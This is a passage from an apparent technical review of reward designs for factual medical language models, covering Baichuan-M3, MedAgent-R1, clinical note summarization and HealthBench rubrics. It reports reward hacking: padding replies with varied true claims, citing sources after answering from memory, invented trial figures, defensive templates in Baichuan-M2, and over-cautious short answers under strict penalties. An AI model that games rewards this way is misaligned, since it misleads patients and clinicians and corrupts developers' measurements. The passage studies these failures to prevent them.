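In the reply with two false claims in ten, if each false claim has a weight of 0.9 and each true one 0.6, the factuality reward is −1.8/6.6, or about −0.27. If the model adds ten paraphrases of one trivial truth with a weight of 0.5, they form a single group, and the reward barely changes, to −1.8/7.1, or about −0.25. If it instead adds ten different trivial truths, each with that weight, the reward improves to −1.8/11.6, or about −0.16, so the model can still reduce the penalty by padding its reply with varied claims.

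The weights are meant to penalize errors in core diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal ones, but it isn't clear that the formula does this. A claim is usually most similar to the sentence it came from, so "a stroke is serious", written as its own sentence, should get a weight near 1. A false claim about a drug interaction in the middle of a long sentence could get less. The weight seems to measure how much of a sentence the claim accounts for rather than how much harm it could do.

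Jiang and colleagues weight each claim by how surprising it is, given a list of things that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person breathes". Trivial truths therefore get a weight near zero. Surprise isn't the same as clinical importance either, but weighting by it discourages padding more directly.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARL*, took another approach at the Chinese company Baidu, in training models to explain medical reports to patients. A claim counts as valid only if it is both supported and relevant to the report or the patient's question. Their reward combines the share of claims that are valid, $P$, with coverage, $C$, which is the number of valid claims divided by a target for that case and capped at 1:

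$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

With a target of ten claims, a reply with eight valid claims and two false ones has $P = C = 0.8$ and gets a reward of 0.8. Adding ten irrelevant true claims lowers $P$ to 0.4 and the reward to 0.53, so the reward now penalizes padding. A reply with a single valid claim has $P = 1$ but $C = 0.1$, so its reward is only 0.18.

Together with a checklist reward and a format reward, this raised the precision of an 8-billion-parameter model from 93.5% to 96.6%. When the verifier judged claims without retrieved documents, precision reached only 94.3%, so the documents account for most of the gain. The method depends on a sensible target, because too high a target creates an incentive for the model to keep making claims after it has run out of true ones.

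### Turning the penalty on as replies improve

To prevent over-caution, Baichuan-M3 multiplies the factuality reward by a switch that depends on the task score:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(R_{\text{task}} - 0.85)/0.2}}$$

The switch $\lambda$ is centered at a task score of 0.85, with a width of 0.2 and a steepness of 10. It is close to 0 for scores below 0.75 and close to 1 above 0.95. For a task score of 0.90, the exponent is −10 × 0.05/0.2 = −2.5, which gives $\lambda$ = 0.924. If the weighted share of bad claims is 0.2, the reward is 0.90 − 0.924 × 0.2, or about 0.715. The table shows the same calculation for other scores.

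| Task score | Switch $\lambda$ | Reward with no bad claims | Reward with a fifth bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.850 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.924 | 0.900 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.950 | 0.751 |

If a fifth of the claims in a weak reply with a task score of 0.75 are false, the penalty is about 0.001. Dou and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty small for such replies. They argue that a strict penalty early on teaches the model to write short, safe answers before it has learned to reason about a case, so they want it to become competent before it becomes accurate.

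This works only if the model's replies improve. Training hardly discourages false claims on questions where the model's task score never gets much above 0.75, and those are probably the hard questions on which a model is most likely to make things up. The penalty might still have some effect when several replies to a question tie on task score, if the training method magnifies small differences, as GRPO does.

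The switch also means that raising a task score in the middle of the range can lower the reward. If the bad share stays at a fifth, raising the task score from 0.81 to 0.89 lowers the reward from about 0.786 to 0.714. A model that can't remove its false claims would get a higher reward by leaving out something useful and staying at 0.81. This drop disappears when the bad share is below 8%. Without the factuality reward, Baichuan-M3 averaged a bad share of about 8%, so the drop matters mainly for replies with more errors than usual.

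### Results in Baichuan-M3

The researchers tested the model on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and checked the claims in its replies with the verifier. Training with the factuality reward lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. A reply with 40 claims would have about one refuted claim instead of two. The HealthBench score fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its high setting, had about as many refuted claims (2.37%), more uncertain ones (2.78%) and a lower score (63.3).

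For this test, GPT-5 extracted the claims and the verifier ran a new search each time, so mistakes in the cache couldn't make the result look better than it was. But the verifier had the same basic design as in training. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the model may have learned to make more claims of that kind, and the test wouldn't detect this.

The appendix compares three rewards from the same starting point. Training on the task score alone raised the HealthBench score to about 0.68 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but it also raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. A reward for completeness can evidently make a medical model less truthful. The plain penalty cut the hallucination rate sharply, but the HealthBench score fell severely, as one would expect if the model became too cautious. The full method lowered the hallucination rate to about 3.5% and kept the HealthBench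 score near 0.665. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the grouping and weights from that of the switch.

Dou and colleagues also probed the model's internal beliefs about its own claims. For supported claims, belief matched output 88.3% of the time. For refuted claims, training raised the match to 44.9%, so more of the remaining errors reflected mistaken beliefs. They conclude that training mostly keeps the model from contradicting what it knows and adds little new knowledge. That seems plausible, since a penalty marks a claim as bad without supplying the correct one. But they go too far in calling the remaining errors predominantly honest, because fewer than half matched the model's beliefs.

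Baichuan released Baichuan-M4, the successor to Baichuan-M3, with Tsinghua University in June 2026. Yang Liang (2026), in *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4*, reports a hallucination rate of 3.3% for M4, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.5, 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rate for M3 was 3.5%, so it has changed little if the measure is the same.

### When the search finds no answer

Baichuan-M3's training penalizes an uncertain claim as heavily as a refuted claim of the same weight. For example, a drug interaction may be real but described in only a few case reports. If the verifier searches the guidelines, finds nothing decisive and labels the claim uncertain, the penalty teaches the model to leave the interaction out. This may do little harm for common conditions, but a patient with a rare disease may need that kind of information. The formula gives no separate credit for warning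 that the evidence is limited.

Min and colleagues found a mild version of this problem even with biographies. When they rechecked 30 claims that their checkers had marked as unsupported, 10% of the labels were wrong, typically because the fact wasn't on the person's own Wikipedia page.

There is a good reason to penalize uncertain claims, though. A search may find the ARISTOTLE trial but nothing about strokes prevented in people over 80, so the invented 62% would be classed as uncertain rather than refuted. Without a penalty for uncertain claims, the model could replace refutable errors with inventions that a search can't refute. A smaller penalty might be a reasonable compromise. Dou and colleagues count an uncertain claim as half a refuted one when they calculate the hallucination rate, but they don't test that weight in their training ablations.

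Xie and colleagues use a more lenient verifier, which accepts a claim without direct evidence if it reflects established medical consensus. This keeps the model from being penalized for stating common medical knowledge, but probably not for correctly describing a rare drug interaction.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a reply a reward of 0 if anything in it contradicts the retrieved web pages and 1 otherwise, so neither padding nor unverified claims affect the reward. On general questions, this cut the rate of incorrect claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B by 39%. The test checked whether the retrieved text supported each claim, so the model doesn't seem to have switched to making up claims that can't be checked. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a reward based on the share of supported claims.

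An all-or-nothing reward could be too harsh for long medical replies. If each of 40 claims independently had a 5% chance of being false, only about 13% of replies would be free of errors. Many groups of sampled replies would then contain no error-free reply for the model to learn from. The reward also gives the same score to a reply with one small slip as to one with ten dangerous errors.

### Mentioning medical concepts

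A reward can be called factual without checking any claims, as in *MEDFACT-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about medical images. It first fine-tuned the model on automatically generated answers, then used GRPO with four rewards: the right answer, the right format, "facts", and reasoning that agrees with the answer.

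For the fact reward, GPT-4 picks a few concepts from each question, and the model earns 0.2 for each one that its reply reflects. A question about signs of lung infection or congestion on a chest radiograph yields the concepts "lung infection", "congestion" and "chest radiography". The replies "the chest radiograph shows lung infection and congestion" and "the chest radiograph shows no lung infection or congestion" would presumably both earn the full 0.6, although at most one is true. A model can earn most of this reward by restating the question.

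On one set of chest X-rays, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 61.2% to 87.5%, and RL with only the answer and format rewards raised it to 94.8%. Adding the fact reward brought it to 96.8%, and the consistency reward to 97.6%. Mentioning the relevant concepts may help the model look for the right things in the image. But the test scored only the yes-or-no answers, so these gains don't show whether the explanations contained fewer false claims.

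## Penalizing claims that the evidence does not support

Baichuan-M3's verifier searches the medical literature to check whether a claim is true. For a model that cites its sources, a simpler check is to read the cited passage and see whether it supports the claim. This takes less medical knowledge, and a clinician can repeat it. But it measures only whether the passage supports the claim, which can be false even with that support or true without it.

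### Truth and support

The table gives four claims that a model might make to the 82-year-old who asks about apixaban.

| Claim | Cited passage | True | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet two of the three conditions. | The label's dosing rule | Yes | Yes |
| Patients who take ketoconazole need half the 5 mg dose. | The same rule, which mentions no other drugs | Yes | No |
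| Everyone over 80 should take 2.5 mg. | A clinic handout that gives this advice | No | Yes |
| Apixaban prevented 62% of strokes in people over 80. | The label's dosing rule | No | No |

The handout is hypothetical, but prescribers in the Korean study often made the same mistake.

A penalty for false claims would apply to the handout's advice and the 62%. If the penalty were for unsupported claims instead, it would still apply to the 62%, but not to the handout's advice, and it would also apply to the ketoconazole warning, which is correct and useful. The model could keep the warning without penalty by finding and citing the part of the label that contains it.

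A claim can also cite a real reference that doesn't support it. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that a search tool for clinicians gave in response to 150 prompts. It confirmed none as invented, but it didn't test whether the references supported the tool's claims. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models that are now old. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

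### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

RL can make this problem worse. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to look things up before it answers. It can search clinical guidelines, drug labels, a database of drugs and medical concepts, and medical research indexed in PubMed. After its last search, the model writes an evidence summary, in which every sentence should cite the supporting search results by number, and then a final answer.

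The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 38,000 worked examples, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported claims. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. Average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%. The fabrication rate, which is the share of claims in the evidence summary that have no citation or cite results that don't support them, also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%.

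The model is likely taking a shortcut. It can recall many of the answers from pre-training, write the justification from memory too, and cite whichever search result looks relevant. If it picks the right option, it gets the same reward as if it had read the results closely, so training reinforces the unsupported sentences along with the correct answer.

One example concerns a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who has had a heart attack. The model found a guideline, cited it correctly and recommended the right pair of drugs. It then added, without a citation, that one of the drugs had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. In that trial, the drug cut those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. A clinician who relied on the model's claim would overestimate the drug's effect on those events nearly threefold.

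The example also shows that a model can have a high fabrication rate without giving many misleading citations. The rate counts claims with no citation together with claims whose citation doesn't support them, though readers can at least see when a citation is missing. Across the models tested, between 2% and 28% of claims had no citation.

### A reward with a gate

To discourage the shortcut, Chen and colleagues made credit for a correct answer depend on whether the cited evidence supports it. Their verifier tests whether the cited passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. For example, the label's dosing rule entails that an 82-year-old who weighs 55 kg should take 2.5 mg, assuming no other drugs affect the dose, but not that every 82-year-old should take that dose. A small language model, trained on pairs of sentences that people have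 labeled, estimates the probability of entailment.

The full reward is

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

- $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the binary reward for the final answer.
- $r_{\text{faith}}$ measures support. Each claim's score is the highest entailment probability among the results it cites, or 0 if it cites none. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of the scores. If any claim doesn't, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5.
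- $g$ is the gate, equal to 1 if $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that returned something relevant to the query.
- $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a penalty for searching, which grows from 0 to −1 as the number of searches approaches eight. Without it, the model could search widely and cite many results for each claim in the hope that one of them fits.

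Suppose the model runs three relevant searches and answers the apixaban question with "5 mg", which matches the reference answer. Its summary contains three claims: the usual dose, which scores 0.90, the two-of-three rule, which scores 0.85, and the invented 62%, which scores 0.30. The average is 0.68, but the 0.30 falls below the threshold, so $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and the gate closes. The correct answer therefore receives no reward, and the total is 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.04, or about −0.09. The table compares this with other answers that use the same three searches.

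| Final answer | Claim scores | Reward with the gate | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Right | 0.90, 0.85 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Right | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Wrong | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With the gate, a right answer with an invented trial figure scores lower than a wrong answer with sound evidence, reversing the order they would otherwise have. This rule is severe, and the verifier it relies on makes mistakes. On 200 test pairs, the entailment model caught 84% of the unsupported claims, but about one in eight of the claims it flagged was supported. A single false alarm removes all credit for a correct answer.

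The rule also rewards the model for writing less. Dropping the claim that scored 0.80 raises the reward slightly, from 1.59 to 1.60, because that claim scored below the average. If all eight answers in a GRPO group contain an unsupported claim, their rewards differ only in the two search terms, so training would teach the model to search less or write better queries, but not to support its claims. This is probably why it helps to fine-tune on well-supported examples first.

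### Results of the gated reward

To measure completeness as well as support, the researchers built a test called MedFaith-Eval from 800 of the benchmark questions. For each question, three physicians read a shared pool of documents and listed the claims that a well-grounded answer should contain. In one example, about a woman with atrial fibrillation and poor kidney function, the list includes apixaban's two-of-three rule. GPT-5.5, which played no part in training, compared each model's claims with the physicians' and judged whether the model's citations supported its claims. The composite score in the table is the average of the five ratings below it, which GPT-5.5 gave on a scale from 0 to 5.

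| Measure | Fine-tuning only | RL on the answer only | RL with the gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Fabrication rate | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Match with physicians' claims (F1) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Composite quality score | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
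| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |

The gated reward cut the fabrication rate to 4.7% without lowering accuracy. GPT-4o with the same search tools was more accurate (84.3%) but had a fabrication rate of 8.8%. The model's match with the physicians' claims also rose by 24 points compared with answer-only RL, so it didn't reduce fabrication by saying less.

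A developer who watched only the composite score could overlook the problem. Answer-only RL raised this average from 3.42 to 3.65 even though nearly a third of the claims lacked support, because the gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the worsening in factual support and overclaiming.

Two physicians confirmed the difference between the two RL models by checking 300 cited claims. They found 29.9% unsupported after answer-only RL and 5.2% after gated RL. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so the gap is more informative than the exact rates. The reward and the fabrication rate cover only the evidence summary, so both would miss an unsupported claim that appeared only in the final answer.

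The HealthBench results concern the reply that a patient would see. On 1,000 of its conversations, the safety score was 64.5 with the gated reward, compared with 51.3 after answer-only RL and 50.5 after fine-tuning. The researchers used GPT-5.5 and their own scoring scale, so these numbers aren't comparable with published HealthBench scores.

They also removed parts of the reward one at a time. The fabrication rate was 12.8% without the gate but with the separate term for support, and 28.5% without either, even though the reward still included the two search terms. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the full model in both cases, which suggests that the model can answer the questions about equally well whether or not it fabricates evidence. Doubling the weight on support improved the match with the physicians' claims to 86.2, but the model began to hedge and accuracy fell by a point.

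Another experiment replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. The model trained only on answers lost 5 points of accuracy (74.6% to 69.4%), so it had evidently been answering mostly from memory. The model with the gated reward lost 17 points (75.1% to 58.5%). Chen and colleagues take this large difference as proof that the second model uses its evidence. The paper says the test used the 800 MedFaith-Eval questions, but the starting accuracies match the averages over the full test sets to two decimal places, so it isn't clear which questions the figures cover. The better-grounded model is also less accurate when a search returns irrelevant results, so it needs to detect when the results don't answer the question.

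A 14-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Its fabrication rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with answer-only RL and was 4.3% with the gated reward. Accuracy was 77.8% with answer-only RL and 78.4% with the gated reward. The smaller model's limited capacity therefore doesn't seem to cause the problem, though nobody has repeated the experiment on a much larger model.

### Visit notes and discharge summaries

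In some tasks the source is fixed, so the model can't affect which source the verifier uses. For example, a model that drafts a note after a doctor's visit should include only what the conversation supports. Omissions are also easier to measure in these tasks, because a verifier can list the facts in the conversation and look for each one in the note.

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, combined both checks in one reward. They used GPT-4o to extract the claims from each conversation once and stored them. During training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o extracted the claims from each note. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note entails. The reward is 10 times their F1 score,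 but in one version it is 0 when F1 is below 0.6.

This cutoff works differently from the gate in MedAgent-R1. A note with precision and recall of 0.8 scores 8 out of 10, even though a fifth of its claims are unsupported. A note with no unsupported claims that covers only 40% of the conversation has an F1 of 0.57 and scores 0. Broader coverage can therefore offset unsupported claims, which may be a bad tradeoff in a medical record.

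After training on about 800 conversations, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. The cutoff made little difference to the scores but reduced training time by a third. On a second set of conversations, precision rose less, from 88.6% to 90.8%. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5, as an outside judge, preferred the trained model's notes for factuality. But in the comparison itself, the two models were nearly tied on factuality, and preferences were clearer on completeness and brevity.

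*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to Thai clinics. The model, Gemma-4-E4B, lists the facts in the conversation and labels each with one of six levels of clinical significance, from facts that affect the diagnosis down to irrelevant ones, before it writes the note. Separate rewards cover the list of facts, the labels, the format, completeness and support. Completeness on held-out visits rose from 44.2% to 62.1% after training on 300 real visits, while the share of supported statements hardly changed (87.0% to 87.1%). On 44 visits from another clinic, that share rose from 87.0% to 89.4%.

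Rewarding only completeness and support, with an ordinary prompt, raised completeness by 23 points but lowered support from 84.7% to 83.5%. Rewarding word overlap with a reference note raised support to 86.8% but lowered completeness from 38.4% to 33.9%. So the support score can improve while the notes leave out more of what the patient said. Kalavantavanich and colleagues acknowledge that the same kinds of judge supplied both the rewards and the test scores, and they had validated those judges against only one physician.

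A related method for discharge documents trains on pairs of drafts instead of using RL. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write patients' discharge instructions from an account of their hospital stay. Clinicians counted 29 unsupported or contradictory items in its drafts. Fine-tuning on instructions written by clinicians raised the count to 57, plausibly because clinicians know more about a patient than the account contains, so their texts teach the model to add unsupported details.

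The researchers then used a program to find medical concepts in a draft that were missing from the source. The model revised its drafts accordingly, and further training taught it to prefer the revised versions. This cut the count to 15. Unsupported items fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. A program that matches concepts will often miss a false statement about something the source does mention, such as an instruction to continue a drug that the hospital stopped.

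Some rewards for clinical summaries are not designed to measure whether the source note supports the summary's claims. *RASPER* (2026) rewards summaries of discharge notes for improving another model's predictions of what will happen to the patient. A summary could earn that reward by overstating a risk that the note mentions only in passing.

A strict check for support can also penalize good clinical writing. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) points out that a visit note should put a patient's words into medical terms and sometimes include an inferred diagnosis that nobody stated. Evaluators that demand explicit support count such inferences as hallucinations. The physicians who checked MedAgent-R1's citations also had to judge inferences. In one case, the passage advised against a drug when a measure of kidney function was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with a value of 72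 needed no dose adjustment. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. A reward based on GPT-5.5's stricter standard would teach a model to leave out some inferences that physicians accept.

### Omitted caveats, idle citations and bad sources

An entailment model checks the claims in an answer but does not detect what the answer omits. "The usual dose of apixaban is 5 mg twice daily", with a citation to the label, would score close to 1. It would still mislead an 82-year-old who weighs 55 kg, because it leaves out the exception for patients of that age and weight. Chen and colleagues list omitted caveats and misleading emphasis among the method's limitations. Their comparison with the physicians' claims can detect some omissions, but only in testing. The rewards for visit notes include completeness during training, which is feasible because each note can be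 compared with a single conversation. For an open question, someone would first have to decide which caveats matter.

A model can also cite a passage accurately but apply it to a patient it does not fit. In an example from *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an untrained model recommended a three-drug treatment for a 12-year-old with leprosy and four skin patches, although that regimen is meant for patients with six or more. Zhang and colleagues added a reward in which a judge model marks each step of the reasoning against yes-or-no criteria, including whether the model appraised the evidence and applied it to this patient. With this addition, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2% accuracy on seven test sets, compared with 56.5% for answer-only RL. Its score for applying evidence rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, so it still failed most of those checks. Zhang and colleagues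 caution that a model may learn to satisfy such criteria and still make unsupported claims.

A cited passage can also support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports signs of it in up to 57% of citations. The test copies a few words from the model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asks the question again. If the model now cites the altered passage instead, the original citation probably didn't show where the answer came from.

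Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls on general questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 9% to 15% of citations moved on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 3% moved on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model named the right actor and cited his biography, then cited a cartoon's plot summary instead after the researchers added four words to that summary. Citing the altered passage is arguably not entirely wrong, since it does contain those words.

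Three search models trained with RL from the same base were no better, and one was slightly worse. This decline is smaller than the near doubling of unsupported claims in MedAgent-R1, but the tests measure different things, and Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages instead of letting it search. They suggest using their test as a reward that penalizes the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. Nobody seems to have tried this in medicine. The entailment reward can't address the problem directly, because it compares a claim with a passage and doesn't measure how the model arrived at the claim. The experiment with irrelevant search results suggests that gated training makes answers depend more on the evidence overall, but it doesn't show which citation mattered for which claim.

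The most serious objection for patients may be that the source itself can be wrong. MedAgent-R1 searches a fixed collection from 2024. If a guideline changed in 2025, the model could lose credit for stating the new advice from memory and gain credit for citing the old advice. It correctly answered 73% of 100 new questions covering 2025 guideline updates, only slightly less than usual, but that figure doesn't show how often the answer depended on the update. Baichuan-M3's live searches reduce this problem, but recent publications have errors too. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes researchers' warnings that invented references are entering the literature behind medical advice.

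A visit note has the same weakness when software transcribes the conversation. If the software records "fifty milligrams" as "fifteen", a note with the wrong dose still matches the transcript. When Kalavantavanich and colleagues replaced human transcripts with automatic ones, the share of supported statements under their reward dropped to 72.7%.

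## Rewarding answers by physicians' criteria

Checking whether an answer's claims are true and supported doesn't detect what the answer leaves out. A rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question, can also reward an answer for including a necessary caveat or asking about a missing fact.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria, about 48,000 in all according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each criterion belongs to one conversation and carries points. A reply gains points for doing something good, such as advising the patient to see a professional for a proper evaluation, and loses points for a fault, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive among the non-hormonal ones.

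OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}.$$

"Meeting" a negative criterion means committing the fault, which lowers the numerator, so a bad reply can score below zero.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how OpenAI tested this grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians on 60,896 examples. In five of HealthBench's seven conversation themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did. It ranked in the top half of physicians in six themes and above the bottom third in all seven. The grader is therefore about as reliable as a typical physician, though physicians disagree about some criteria.

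Two of the themes, "context seeking" and "responding under uncertainty", directly concern honest uncertainty. Yang and colleagues found that many criteria of this kind involve different facts but share the principle that the model should notice when information is missing and ask for it.

OpenAI has since published HealthBench Professional (2026), which tests models on real chats with clinicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that OpenAI's newer evaluations also penalize longer answers, presumably because length had become an easy way to collect points. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, *Baichuan-M3* reported a score of 44.4 in February 2026, compared with 42.0 for GPT-5.2. These were the leading models at the time, and both earned fewer than half the points. Newer models have since replaced them.

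### A rubric for the apixaban question

The table gives a small rubric for two answers to the 82-year-old who asks about apixaban. The criteria and points are invented for illustration. One answer is the reply in which the model asks for the patient's weight and creatinine. The other is the 5 mg answer with the invented trial figure, padded with the dosing rule, a bleeding warning, a question about other medicines and advice to check with the prescriber.

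| Criterion | Points | Question back | Padded dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the two-of-three rule for the lower dose | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for weight and latest creatinine | +7 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other medicines | +4 | No | Yes |
| Warns about bleeding | +3 | No | Yes |
| Tells the patient to confirm the dose with the prescriber | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a fact about the patient or a trial | −8 | No | Yes |

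The positive points add up to 25. The answer that asks a question back earns 18 of them and scores 18/25 = 0.72. The answer that gives a padded dose also earns 18 but loses 8 for the invented figure, so it scores 10/25 = 0.40. Without the penalty in the last row, the two answers would tie, even though the second gives a possibly wrong dose with made-up evidence.

For training, Baichuan's developers give each criterion a weight $w_i$ between −10 and 10 and rescale the total so that it always lies between 0 and 1:

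$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. The reply that asks a question back gets (18 + 8)/33 = 0.79, and the padded dose gets (10 + 8)/33 = 0.55. Under this formula a reply earns credit for every fault it avoids, so even a blank reply would get 8/33, or 0.24.

### Turning criteria into rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics as the reward in GRPO. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and compared two ways of producing the reward.

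In the explicit version, the verifier judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has two essential criteria, one important one and one optional one, an answer that satisfies only the essential criteria gets 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. In the implicit version, the verifier reads the answer with the whole rubric and gives it a single score from 1 to 10.

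The implicit version did best, with a HealthBench score up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained with a verifier that gave marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

Another experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing, which allowed a comparison with the physicians' own criteria.

| What the verifier had besides the conversation and the reply | HealthBench score |
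|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the verifier a good reference answer accounts for about 8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows, and turning that answer into criteria accounts for about 4. The physicians' criteria did no better than the model's, even though the test also used physicians' criteria. Expert knowledge evidently matters, but a reference answer can supply it.

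Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. There is a further problem in one of their sample rubrics, which is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its only pitfall, worth 1 point against 5 for each essential criterion, is failing to mention the risk of rapid correction. Because the rubric has no other negative criterion, an answer would lose no points for inventing a trial result.

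### Twenty-nine criteria for many questions

Writing criteria for every new question is expensive. Yang and colleagues, at the health company Optum, tried to distill the physicians' criteria into a short list that developers could reuse. They started with HealthBench's health data tasks, the theme on which leading models did worst. A program grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts corrected the groups, producing 29 general criteria. For example, one physician's criterion about preserving a patient's details and another's about not making up laboratory results both became part of a criterion against unsupported claims. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments, with 95% agreement.

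For each question, a language model first picks the criteria that apply. A rule about the layout of a clinical note, for instance, has no place in a question about a diagnosis. The reward is then the average over the $n$ chosen criteria:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} s_c$$

The score $s_c$ is +1 if the reply meets a positive criterion, −1 if it commits a listed fault and 0 otherwise. Suppose the criteria chosen for the apixaban question are recognizing that information is missing, asking for it, and (as a fault) making unsupported claims. The reply that asks for the missing information gets (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, the reply that gives only a dose gets 0 if the verifier doesn't count the dose itself as unsupported, and the reply with the invented creatinine gets −0.33. Every criterion counts equally, so meeting any one positive criterion cancels the penalty for an invented laboratory value.

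Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B this way and tested them with the physicians' original criteria. Both models did better than copies trained with generic criteria or with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and came close to copies trained with the physicians' criteria. They also did best on a Chinese test with a different set of criteria. Selecting the relevant criteria for each question raised Qwen3-8B's score on held-out health data tasks to 0.345, from 0.051 when all 29 criteria applied to every question.

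The model also saw the chosen criteria in its prompt during training, so some of the benefit may come from the instructions rather than the reward. Adding the criteria to the prompt improved even GPT-5, which the researchers didn't train. Replies didn't get longer, but Yang and colleagues warn that a model could still learn stock phrases or needless disclaimers that satisfy the verifier.

### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

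Baichuan's developers saw such behavior in Baichuan-M2, whose rubric training they describe as highly susceptible to reward hacking. The model became wordy, relied on defensive templates and invented details.

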